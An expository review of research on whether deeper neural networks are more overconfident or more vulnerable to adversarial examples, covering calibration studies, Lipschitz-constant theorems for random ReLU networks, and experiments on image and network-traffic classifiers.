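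Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on several kinds of unfamiliar image whose pixel values stayed within the legal range. The table shows the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, for which the lowest possible value is 10%. The first had standard training. The second was also trained to give every class the same probability on smoothed noise. For the third, the researchers searched near each noise image for one that made the network more confident, and trained the network to be unsure about that image instead.

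| Images | Standard training | Trained on noise | Trained on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Smoothed noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

After standard training, the network was less confident on all the unfamiliar images than on the test photographs, unless someone searched for images that raised its confidence. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) similarly reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. If all the classes are equally common, that guess gives them equal probabilities, so confidence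 falls.

This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees high confidence only at a large enough scale. It is also compatible with fooling images, because a network can have low confidence on most unfamiliar images and still have very high confidence on the exceptions that an attacker searches for.

Training on noise made the second network unsure about ordinary noise, but a search still found nearby images that it classified with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, and a single gradient step could still fool it. The third network resisted the search, and its error rate on test photographs was 8.44%, slightly lower than the 8.87% after standard training. But it was just as confident as the first network about photographs of other objects. It still reached 99.9% confidence when the researchers scaled up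 noise without clipping it, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

These three networks have the same depth, but their confidence on noise found by search ranges from 11.2% to 100%, so training can make a large difference. Neither Hein and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of depth by changing only the number of layers.

### Are deeper networks too confident about ordinary images?

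Researchers have studied the effect of depth much more closely on ordinary test images, where they can compare confidence with accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if the two match, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Calibration on these images does not measure whether the classifier is confident about static, because the test includes no static.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another holds 400 with a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50%. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage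 points.

The best-known evidence that depth makes calibration worse comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. Calibration error grew substantially when they added layers and kept 64 filters in each, but it also grew when they kept the depth at 14 layers and made the network wider.

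Their comparison of different designs shows the same mixture of causes. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 4.85% for a five-layer LeNet and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. Yet a wide ResNet with 32 layers had an error of 15.0%, almost as high as the 110-layer network's.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a network's capacity to fit its training data matters, whether it comes from depth or width. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising the probability of a correct label from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network can do this for more of its training images, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new ones. They also found worse calibration with less weight decay and with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside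 a network during training. They did not claim to have shown that any of these factors causes poor calibration.

When training stops also affects how confident a network is. People who train classifiers care mostly about the error rate, so they often continue after the test loss, which penalises confident mistakes, has started to rise. In one of Guo and colleagues' networks, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was getting worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the poor calibration of some image classifiers to this extra training.

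Much of the overconfidence is easy to remove. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number and never changes which class comes first. They chose the number using images held out from training. This reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, below the 2.02% that the five-layer LeNet reached with the same method. The deeper network's logits were too large, but their relative sizes still contained good information about which predictions to trust. Temperature scaling works for ordinary images because the number only has to suit images like those used to choose it. It cannot stop confidence from growing as someone scales an image up.

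Overconfidence on ordinary data does not require depth either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues showed logistic regression, which has a single layer, to be inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) examines networks with several exits at different depths, each of which can classify an image without running the remaining layers. In one such network for CIFAR-100, the calibration error rose from 6.2% at the first exit to 13.9% at the eighth, while accuracy rose from 65.1% to 74.9%. This supports a link between depth and overconfidence, but the exits share layers and training, so they may not behave like separate networks of different depths.

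The link is much weaker across newer designs. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and were better than the eight-layer AlexNet. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration errors on ordinary ImageNet images. One large vision transformer had a calibration error of 1.7%, against 1.0% for a smaller one, but it misclassified only 11.8% of images, against 19.4%. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted photographs, the larger models were better calibrated in most families.

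These comparisons don't isolate depth because larger models in a family are often both deeper and wider. Calibration error is also hard to measure. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of ResNets, more accurate models could appear better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used to estimate the error.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three image models with modern designs and training methods, tend to be less confident than their accuracy justifies on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6% and the older model's to 2.1%.

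One possible reason for low confidence is label smoothing, in which the training labels give a little probability to every class instead of all of it to the correct one. Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in only one model family, the only one trained with label smoothing. They warned that such models can seem to become better calibrated on corrupted images just because their accuracy falls towards their already low confidence. Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern in the newer models, whose calibration error fell as corruption became more severe. Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so a high value for a large modern network may mean that it is underconfident.

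## Should depth make a network more sensitive in principle?

Depth might make a network more sensitive to small changes in a photograph because each layer may enlarge the change that reaches it, whereas the argument that depth affects confidence has a different basis.

### Multiplying the layers together

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the first layer has a Lipschitz constant L₁, a change r in the image changes that layer's output by at most L₁‖r‖. The second layer can magnify this by at most L₂, and so on. For a network with K layers,

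L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

Szegedy and colleagues worked out this bound for AlexNet. In a ReLU layer, the constants added to the weighted sums cancel when we compare two inputs, and replacing negative values with zero can't move two numbers farther apart. Only the weight matrix can magnify a change, by a factor of at most its norm, or largest singular value. A convolution is also a matrix, so the same method covers every layer with learned weights.

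| AlexNet layer | Bound for the layer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Leaving aside AlexNet's normalisation layers, the network can magnify a change by at most about 790,000.

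The effect of depth on the product depends on whether the typical layer has a norm above or below 1:

| Norm of each layer | 5 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 38 | 9,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

### Why a large bound does not show a weakness

The product is reached only if every layer stretches the change as much as it can, but one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound is 4. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

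Even the true Lipschitz constant would not determine how easy a network is to attack. It is the largest factor by which the network amplifies a change in its input, and that maximum may occur at a point that resembles no photograph. It also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the constant ten times as large but changes no labels. An attacker has to close the gap between the top logit and a rival, and that gap also grows tenfold, so sensitivity matters only relative to the gap.

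Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, though a small one can rule them out. If the gap is G and its own Lipschitz constant is at most B, no change smaller than G/B can switch the label. For AlexNet, B is √2 × 790,000, so a gap of 10 guarantees the label only against changes with an L2 norm below about 0.000009. That guarantee is useless, because an image file cannot record a change nearly that small in even one colour value. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

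### Counting paths through a random network

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Theorists have made more progress with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how large the gradient of a logit is at a typical input. It assumes He initialisation, a standard method that draws each weight with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which sets about half the values to zero.

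The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a unit along it outputs zero. Different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. Each step multiplies a path's expected square by 1/n, which is 2/n for the weight times 1/2 for the chance that the unit is active.

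Adding a hidden layer of 100 units creates 100 times as many paths, but each path has an extra step that divides its expected square by 100, so the total stays the same. Whatever the network's depth and width, the expected square of the gradient for one pixel is 1/d, where d is the number of input values, so the gradient's typical size is 1/√d.

An attacker who may change every value by ε can move the logit by about

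ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

This growth is slower than in Goodfellow's formula, ε × m × n, with the average weight m held fixed, because He initialisation makes the weights smaller for larger images. With ε = 0.007, the logit moves by about 0.2 for a greyscale digit with 784 values and by about 2.7 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values, regardless of the network's depth.

The proof makes several assumptions:

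- The ReLUs switch off half of the units, independently of the weights.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights attached to the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel has an equivalent set of paths to the output. This is exact for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones, apart from the edges of the image.

These assumptions are reasonable at initialisation, but training makes the weights depend on one another. The theorems also don't cover residual networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. This gap matters because many of the deepest image classifiers are residual.

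To test whether this effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of weights on each size. After standard training, the gradients still grew with the square root of the input dimension, and networks trained on larger images were easier to attack, but accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

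The enlarged images contain no new information, so a network could average each block of copied pixels back into one and be no more vulnerable than before. Standard training did not produce this solution. These experiments varied image size, not network depth, so they support the prediction about input dimension after training but do not test the prediction about depth.

### The worst input for a random network

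The gradient could be small at typical inputs but very large at an unusual one. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) bounds the largest gradient over all inputs. For deep ReLU networks, the lower bound does not grow with depth, but the upper bound grows by a factor of about 4.2 per layer, and the true value could lie anywhere between them.

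Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed the gap for very wide networks with no added constants, or biases, in their layers. Under the usual He initialisation, the Lipschitz constant for changes measured in the L2 norm is, up to a fixed factor,

√(1 + ln L),

where L is the number of hidden layers. The product of the layers' norms gives a wildly different impression. A large square matrix of He-initialised weights has a norm of about 2.83, so the product grows by that factor with every such layer.

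| Layers | Product of norms | √(1 + ln L) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 181 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 billion | 2.0 |
| 50 | 4 × 10²² | 2.2 |

Greater depth increases a network's worst-case sensitivity, but going from 5 layers to 50 raises the Lipschitz constant by only about 40% if the fixed factor is the same at both depths.

The proof requires the width to be at least proportional to d × L⁶ × (1 + ln L). Even with a proportionality constant of 1, a 50-layer network for MNIST digits would need about 60 trillion units in each layer. Narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The bounds are also looser for networks with biases. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as √(1 + ln L) and no faster than √L plus a term that depends on the width.

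### How the starting weights change the answer

Other theorists have measured the effect of an average change instead of the worst one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, defined perturbation stability as

P(f, ε) = E‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖,

where x̂ is a random point within an L2 distance ε of the input x, and the average runs over inputs, random points and starting weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network. Because x̂ is random, this does not measure resistance to an attacker, who would choose the most damaging direction.

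Zhu and colleagues proved upper bounds for wide networks in "lazy" training, where the weights hardly move from their starting values. For a network with L layers, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, the bound on P/ε under He initialisation is proportional to

√(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

LeCun initialisation, an older method, gives each weight a variance of 1/n instead of 2/n. The ReLU still removes about half of the signal's squared size at each layer, and the smaller variance doesn't compensate for this loss. A change is therefore multiplied by about 0.71 at each layer, and the bound has an extra factor of 0.71^(L−2).

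The table works out both bounds for MNIST digits and a width of 10,000, with all the unspecified constants set to 1.

| Layers | He initialisation | LeCun initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 92 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1,166 | 0.00007 |

Under He initialisation, depth hardly affects the bound until L³ becomes comparable to the width, after which the bound rises steeply. Under LeCun initialisation, the shrinking factor eventually makes the bound fall with depth, although the bound rises between 10 and 20 layers. A third recipe, which theorists use to study the neural tangent kernel (a simplified description of very wide networks), behaves much like He initialisation.

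These are still upper bounds, and a large increase in a bound need not mean a large increase in the networks' sensitivity. For example, Zhu and colleagues compare their own bound, which grows only polynomially with depth, with a 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues that grows by a factor of 2.83 per layer. In experiments on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers, however, Zhu and colleagues found that average stability worsened with depth under He initialisation and improved under LeCun initialisation, as predicted.

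The benefit under LeCun initialisation comes only from scaling down the logits. The networks in the theorem have no biases, so a LeCun network is a He network with every layer's weights divided by √2. At initialisation, this divides all the logits by 32 over ten layers. Small changes to the input have 1/32 of the effect, but the gaps between the logits are also 1/32 as large, so the label is exactly as easy to switch as in the He network. The shrinking signal also makes deep networks hard to train from this starting point, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

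### Do random networks have adversarial examples?

A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because the gradient might change before the attacker has moved the input far enough to flip its label. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that this is unlikely in random ReLU networks of constant depth with a single output, whose sign is the label. For any fixed input, a small step up or down the gradient, as needed, flips the sign with high probability.

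Their argument starts from a random linear function, f(x) = w · x. In a space with many dimensions, a random w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so f(x) is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x straight along w changes the output at a rate of ‖w‖, so a step of about

‖x‖/√d

is enough to bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this is about 0.3% of the length of x.

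The rest of the proof shows that a random ReLU network is nearly linear over such a short distance. Its gradient changes only when units switch on or off. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and showed that each term is small compared with the gradient. The hard part is proving this for every point near x at once. The bottleneck, which is the narrowest layer the signals have passed through so far, helps by limiting the number of dimensions in which the signals from those points can differ.

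The constants in the theorem make the step size that is guaranteed to work grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. This doesn't show that deeper networks need larger steps, since the constants may reflect the method of proof.

At extreme depth the result reverses. Each random ReLU layer tends to bring the signals from different inputs closer together. If two signals are at an angle θ before a wide layer, the cosine of the angle after it is about

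sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two perpendicular signals are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. Bartlett and colleagues proved that with enough layers and a suitable width, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of the same length, so small changes cannot flip its sign. Such a network is robust only because its output hardly depends on its input. The theorem requires at least d³ layers for an input with d dimensions, which is about 480 million for an MNIST digit. How sensitivity changes between a few layers and that depth remained an open question.

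### What a network can represent and what training finds

Goodfellow and colleagues called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided". Unlike a linear classifier, a network with at least one hidden layer can have a constant score near each training point and still give different scores to different points, because with enough units it can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

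For example, suppose there is one input, and the score should be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The linear solution f(x) = x responds to every change. A network with two hidden units can compute

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75),

which stays at 0 up to x = 0.25, climbs to 1 at x = 0.75 and remains there. It ignores any change of up to 0.25 around either point, even though its Lipschitz constant is 2 and that of the linear function is 1. If the label switches at a score of 0.5, both functions put the boundary at x = 0.5, so the flat parts bring no extra safety in this simple case. The hidden layer is useful when the classes need a curved or broken boundary to keep it far from the data.

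The argument favours networks with a hidden layer over those without one, but it applies equally to networks with 10 layers and networks with 100. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, it also does not show that training will find a robust function. Standard training rewards correct labels on the training images, and many functions that label them correctly are not robust.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that this can happen even when a robust solution exists. The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer and data points that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some of these networks classify the data correctly and resist input changes of size up to about √d. But gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to networks that far smaller changes can fool on every training example. This holds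 for any starting weights, provided the training loss reaches zero. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to other data and shows that choosing a different width does not solve the problem. These networks have only one hidden layer, so their fragility comes from the training method and the data, not from depth.

The number of parameters also limits what a network can represent. Dirksen and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a model which fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training examples. Extra layers could therefore make a robust solution possible by adding parameters, but so could extra width. Geuchen and colleagues stress that the theorem does not imply that a network with enough parameters will be robust.

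### Predictions for trained networks

If trained networks kept the statistics of random ones, the theorems would lead to four predictions:

- Networks of different depth should have similar gradients if they take images of the same size, while larger images should make any of them more sensitive.
- Any harm from added depth should grow slowly, and should be smaller in wider networks.
- The effect of depth on average stability could change direction with the starting weights, at least where training barely moves them.
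- Removing layers should not remove adversarial examples, since networks with one hidden layer already have them.

The product of the layers' norms is only an upper limit on a network's sensitivity, so it does not predict that deeper networks will be easier to attack. It would be a good estimate of sensitivity if training aligned the layers, so that each one stretched the directions that the previous one had already stretched. Vulnerability would then rise by a roughly constant factor with each added layer, unless the gaps between the logits grew as fast. The theorems about random weights do not rule this out, because they assume that the layers are independent, and aligned layers would not be.

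## Are deeper networks easier to attack after standard training?

In experiments on trained networks, some researchers found that deeper networks tolerate larger adversarial changes to their inputs, and others found the opposite. The experiments used different attacks and data, and adding layers usually changed something else about the networks too.

### Comparing equally accurate networks

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, with 50 channels in each hidden layer. Where necessary, they stopped training early so that all three networks had an error rate of about 35%. They then used the DeepFool attack to estimate the L2 norm of the smallest change that would switch each image's label, and divided it by the norm of the image.

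Adding a second hidden layer made the network clearly harder to fool, but a third made little difference. Changing the number of channels in the one-layer network had almost no effect. On average, a change of about 0.3% of the image's norm was enough to fool either VGG-16 or VGG-19, two ImageNet networks with 16 and 19 layers.

Fawzi and colleagues think that depth makes a classifier harder to fool by making it more flexible. They illustrate this with images of 2 × 2 pixels that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier and a quadratic one can both classify every unaltered image correctly. The linear classifier can separate the two classes only by their total brightness, so if a is 0.05, a change with an L2 norm of 0.1 fools it. The quadratic classifier, which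 multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change with a norm of 0.71.

A more flexible classifier helped less on photographs than on digits. For telling the digits 4 and 5 apart, the average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.08 for a linear classifier to 0.24 for a cubic one. For telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, it was 0.04 for both.

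Matching the networks' accuracy matters because more accurate models can be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and reports that the change needed to fool a model rises linearly with the logarithm of its error rate. By this rule, cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% reduces the change needed by as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Among models of similar design, however, the deeper ones were slightly harder to fool with changes measured in the max norm, though design affected robustness more than size did.

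Deeper models are often more accurate, so comparing different designs could make depth look harmful even if adding layers to any one design helps a little. Early stopping avoids this problem, but a network stopped at a 35% error rate may not behave like one that has finished training.

### How a small change grows in a trained network

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) makes the strongest claim that deeper image classifiers are easier to attack. Kent compares a network's layers to the time steps of a chaotic system, in which two nearly identical starting points drift apart exponentially. His attack alters an image in five gradient steps to move the network's output as far as possible from its original value. His "susceptibility ratio" is the change in the output divided by the change in the image, averaged over images and attack sizes.

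Kent trained five ResNets on Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes, and tested them only on images that every network in the study classified correctly.

| Network | Susceptibility ratio |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 781 |
| ResNet-34 | 791 |
| ResNet-50 | 854 |
| ResNet-101 | 893 |
| ResNet-152 | 847 |

ResNet-152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet-18, but its ratio is only 8% higher. In one test on ResNet-18, small changes grew 747-fold, or by a factor of about 1.44 per layer. At that rate, ResNet-152 would multiply a change by about 10²⁴. The largest increase in the table is between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where the design also changes from two-layer blocks to three-layer blocks with more output channels.

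Depth had a larger effect in convolutional networks without skip connections, the links that add a block's input back to its output. Kent built these networks in four widths, and the ranges in this table cover all four.

| Convolutional layers | Ratio before training | Ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5–0.7 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.6–1.0 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7–15 | 2,361–2,846 |
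| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 |

After training, the ratio was about five times as high with 32 layers as with 2, but at 64 layers it fell for three of the four widths. Width had no clear effect. Kent concludes that adding layers increases vulnerability faster than it increases accuracy.

A higher susceptibility ratio, like a higher Lipschitz constant, makes labels easier to switch only if the gaps between the logits do not also grow. Suppose the highest two of a network's five logits are 2.1 and 0.6. The smallest change that makes them tie moves both to 1.35, a root-mean-square change of 0.474 across the five logits. If the susceptibility ratio is 25, the attacker needs to change the image by about 0.474 / 25, or 0.019.

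Kent also measured accuracy under attack, which takes the gaps into account. Networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.91 at an attack size of 0.01, which supports his claim about the plain networks. But the plain network with two convolutional layers kept about as much accuracy under attack as the ResNets, including ResNet-152, so a network's design can matter far more than its depth.

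### What batch normalisation and skip connections contribute

Before training, the plain networks with 32 layers were 146 to 259 times as sensitive as those with 2. The theorems on random ReLU networks predict very little growth with depth, but they do not cover batch normalisation, which Kent used after every convolution. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images and divides the result by the standard deviation.

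A rough calculation suggests that batch normalisation could account for most of this growth. Suppose a unit's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 across the images in a batch. A ReLU has two effects:

- It reduces the variance between images from 1 to about 0.34.
- It halves the expected square of a tiny change to one image, because the change passes through only when the unit is active.

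In the next layer, batch normalisation brings the variance back to 1, which divides the square of the tiny change by 0.34. Overall, the square grows by a factor of 0.5/0.34, or 1.47, and the change itself by 1.21. Over 30 layers, the change grows about 300-fold, close to what Kent observed. He initialisation only makes up for the factor of 0.5, so without batch normalisation the change would typically stay the same size.

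Batch normalisation makes the growth of a small change more serious. It keeps the differences between images at a fixed size, so as the change grows, it makes up more and more of the difference between one image and another. Kent describes batch normalisation as a restraint because it stops signals from growing without limit. The calculation applies only before training, when the weights are random. Kent did not train the same networks without batch normalisation, so his results cannot show how much of the fivefold increase after training comes from it.

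Skip connections may explain why depth matters so little in the ResNets. A block with a skip connection computes x + F(x). If F magnifies a change by a factor of at most c, the block magnifies it by at most 1 + c. Fifty blocks with c = 0.02 would magnify a change by a factor of at most 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. Extra blocks add little sensitivity if each makes only a small correction to its input.

### Random noise is a weaker test

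Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, found that depth helped ResNets resist noise, but they tested random noise, not worst-case attacks. They trained networks on MNIST until each reached 99% accuracy on validation images, except for a network with one hidden layer, which reached 97% on the test set. They then altered up to 200 randomly chosen pixels in each test digit, either anywhere in the image or only in the strokes, in the background or along the edges.

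The researchers compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. When the noise was along the edges, each deeper network did better than the last. With the other kinds of noise, ResNet-34 did badly within the first 50 alterations, but ResNet-50 did well. These two networks also use different types of block, so the improvement may not be due to depth.

Depth looks less helpful when networks of different designs are compared. After 200 alterations along the edges, ResNet-50 classified 39.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 60.9% for the network with one hidden layer. VGG-19, which has no skip connections, did better than ResNet-50 against all four kinds of noise. Cheng and Hu suggest that skip connections may be a weakness, but the networks they compared also differ in many other ways.

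Resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to an attacker. DeepFool cut the accuracy of a similar convolutional network to 13%, while ResNet-50 kept between 30% and 51% after 200 random alterations. Fawzi and colleagues' linear digit classifier could withstand random noise about twelve times as large as the average change an attacker needed to fool it.

### Network traffic and digits

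elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, compared two kinds of data. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers to detect malicious computer traffic, and trained networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST. They then attacked both sets with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

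The number of weights in the second column follows from the sizes of the layers.

| Hidden layers | Weights in the traffic network | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.1 | Digits correct, ε = 0.04 | Digits correct, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,056 | 70.0% | 76.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,312 | 53.3% | 76.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 29,696 | 28.5% | 74.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 144,384 | 32.5% | 75.0% | 50.1% |
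| 5 | 152,512 | 0.0% | 73.4% | 45.1% |

Without an attack, all five traffic networks detected at least 99.9% of malicious traffic. Under the strongest attack, the deepest network detected none of it, but its overall accuracy was still 80% because most of the traffic was harmless.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference between the two datasets to the number of inputs. A digit has 784 pixels, which already gives an attacker plenty to work with even if the network is shallow. The traffic data has only 78 features, so a shallow network offers some natural protection that extra layers can remove.

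The number of weights is another possible explanation. Going from one hidden layer to five multiplies the weights by 30 in the traffic network but by only 4 in the digit network. The hidden layers also have different widths, from 64 to 512 units. The digit networks classified only 87% to 91% of unaltered digits correctly, which is unusually low, so their results may not apply to well-trained classifiers.

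The same researchers, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), tested about 2,200 configurations in a follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They varied the number of input features, the activation function (the non-linear function that each unit applies) and the use of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Besides FGSM, they used two attacks that take many small steps, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method. The average success rate of all three attacks rose with depth, so the original result did not depend on using a single weak attack. The rate also rose with depth for each of the three activation functions. But the hidden layers had the same uneven widths as before, so the follow-up does not separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights either.

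The attacks in both studies changed the features directly. Real attackers must change the traffic itself without breaking it, and the researchers consider gradient-based attacks impractical against deployed detectors.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

In the digit results above, the shallowest network did 3 percentage points better than the deepest at ε = 0.04, but 10 points worse at ε = 0.1. A study that tested only one of these budgets would have missed this reversal.

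The distance to the nearest error can also rank networks differently from the success rate at a fixed budget. Suppose fooling network A on four images takes changes of 1, 1, 1 and 9, while fooling network B takes a change of 2 on every image.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to an error | 3 | 2 | A |
| Images fooled with a budget of 1.5 | 75% | 0% | B |
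| Images fooled with a budget of 3 | 75% | 100% | A |

Fawzi and colleagues based their finding that depth helps on the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network, whereas the traffic studies use results at fixed perturbation budgets. These measures could disagree even on the same networks. A curve of robust accuracy at many budgets avoids this problem because it shows which network is more robust at each budget.

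### When weak gradients make a network look robust

An attack may fail because a network is robust, or because its gradient gives the attack nothing to follow, which researchers call gradient masking. Gradient masking can happen even in the network with two hidden units described earlier, whose score is flat up to x = 0.25 and whose label switches at x = 0.5. At x = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, so an attack that starts there and follows the gradient never moves, even with a budget of 0.6, although trying a few values of x would find the error.

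Very confident networks can cause a similar problem. In a detector with one output, the gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability of the correct answer. If that answer is "malicious" and the logit is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds P to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Multiplying all the logits by ten could therefore make a network look immune without changing any of its predicted labels. This could make deeper networks seem harder to attack than they are, since Guo and colleagues found overly large logits in a very deep ResNet. An attack that uses the logits instead of the loss avoids this problem.

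In their follow-up, elShehaby and Matrawy found that networks with ReLUs resisted attacks better than those with two smoother activation functions, tanh and ELU. They attribute this to gradient masking, because a ReLU has a gradient of zero for negative inputs. They recommend shallow ReLU networks as a "no-defense defense". But they tested only gradient-based attacks. If masking is the reason, the advantage may disappear against attacks that do not use gradients, which they consider the most practical kind. The effect of depth also appeared with tanh and ELU, so masking by ReLUs is less likely to explain it.

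Their confidence results may also be a sign of masking. Attacks succeeded most often against the deepest networks, but the probability of the correct class typically fell very little. The researchers infer that deep networks make confident mistakes. But a mistake requires that probability to fall to 50% or less, so a small typical drop means most attacks barely changed the network's output. Vanishing gradients in very confident networks could produce this pattern. If so, the deep networks are even more vulnerable than the success rates suggest.

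### What a fair comparison would require

None of these experiments changes depth alone.

| Experiment | What changed with depth | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Number of weights, possibly training time | Accuracy, channels per layer |
| Cheng and Hu, ResNets | Number of weights, block design | Approximate accuracy, use of skip connections |
| Kent, ResNets | Number of weights, block design | Training method, use of skip connections |
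| Kent, plain networks | Number of weights, accuracy, number of batch normalisation steps | Channels per layer, training method |
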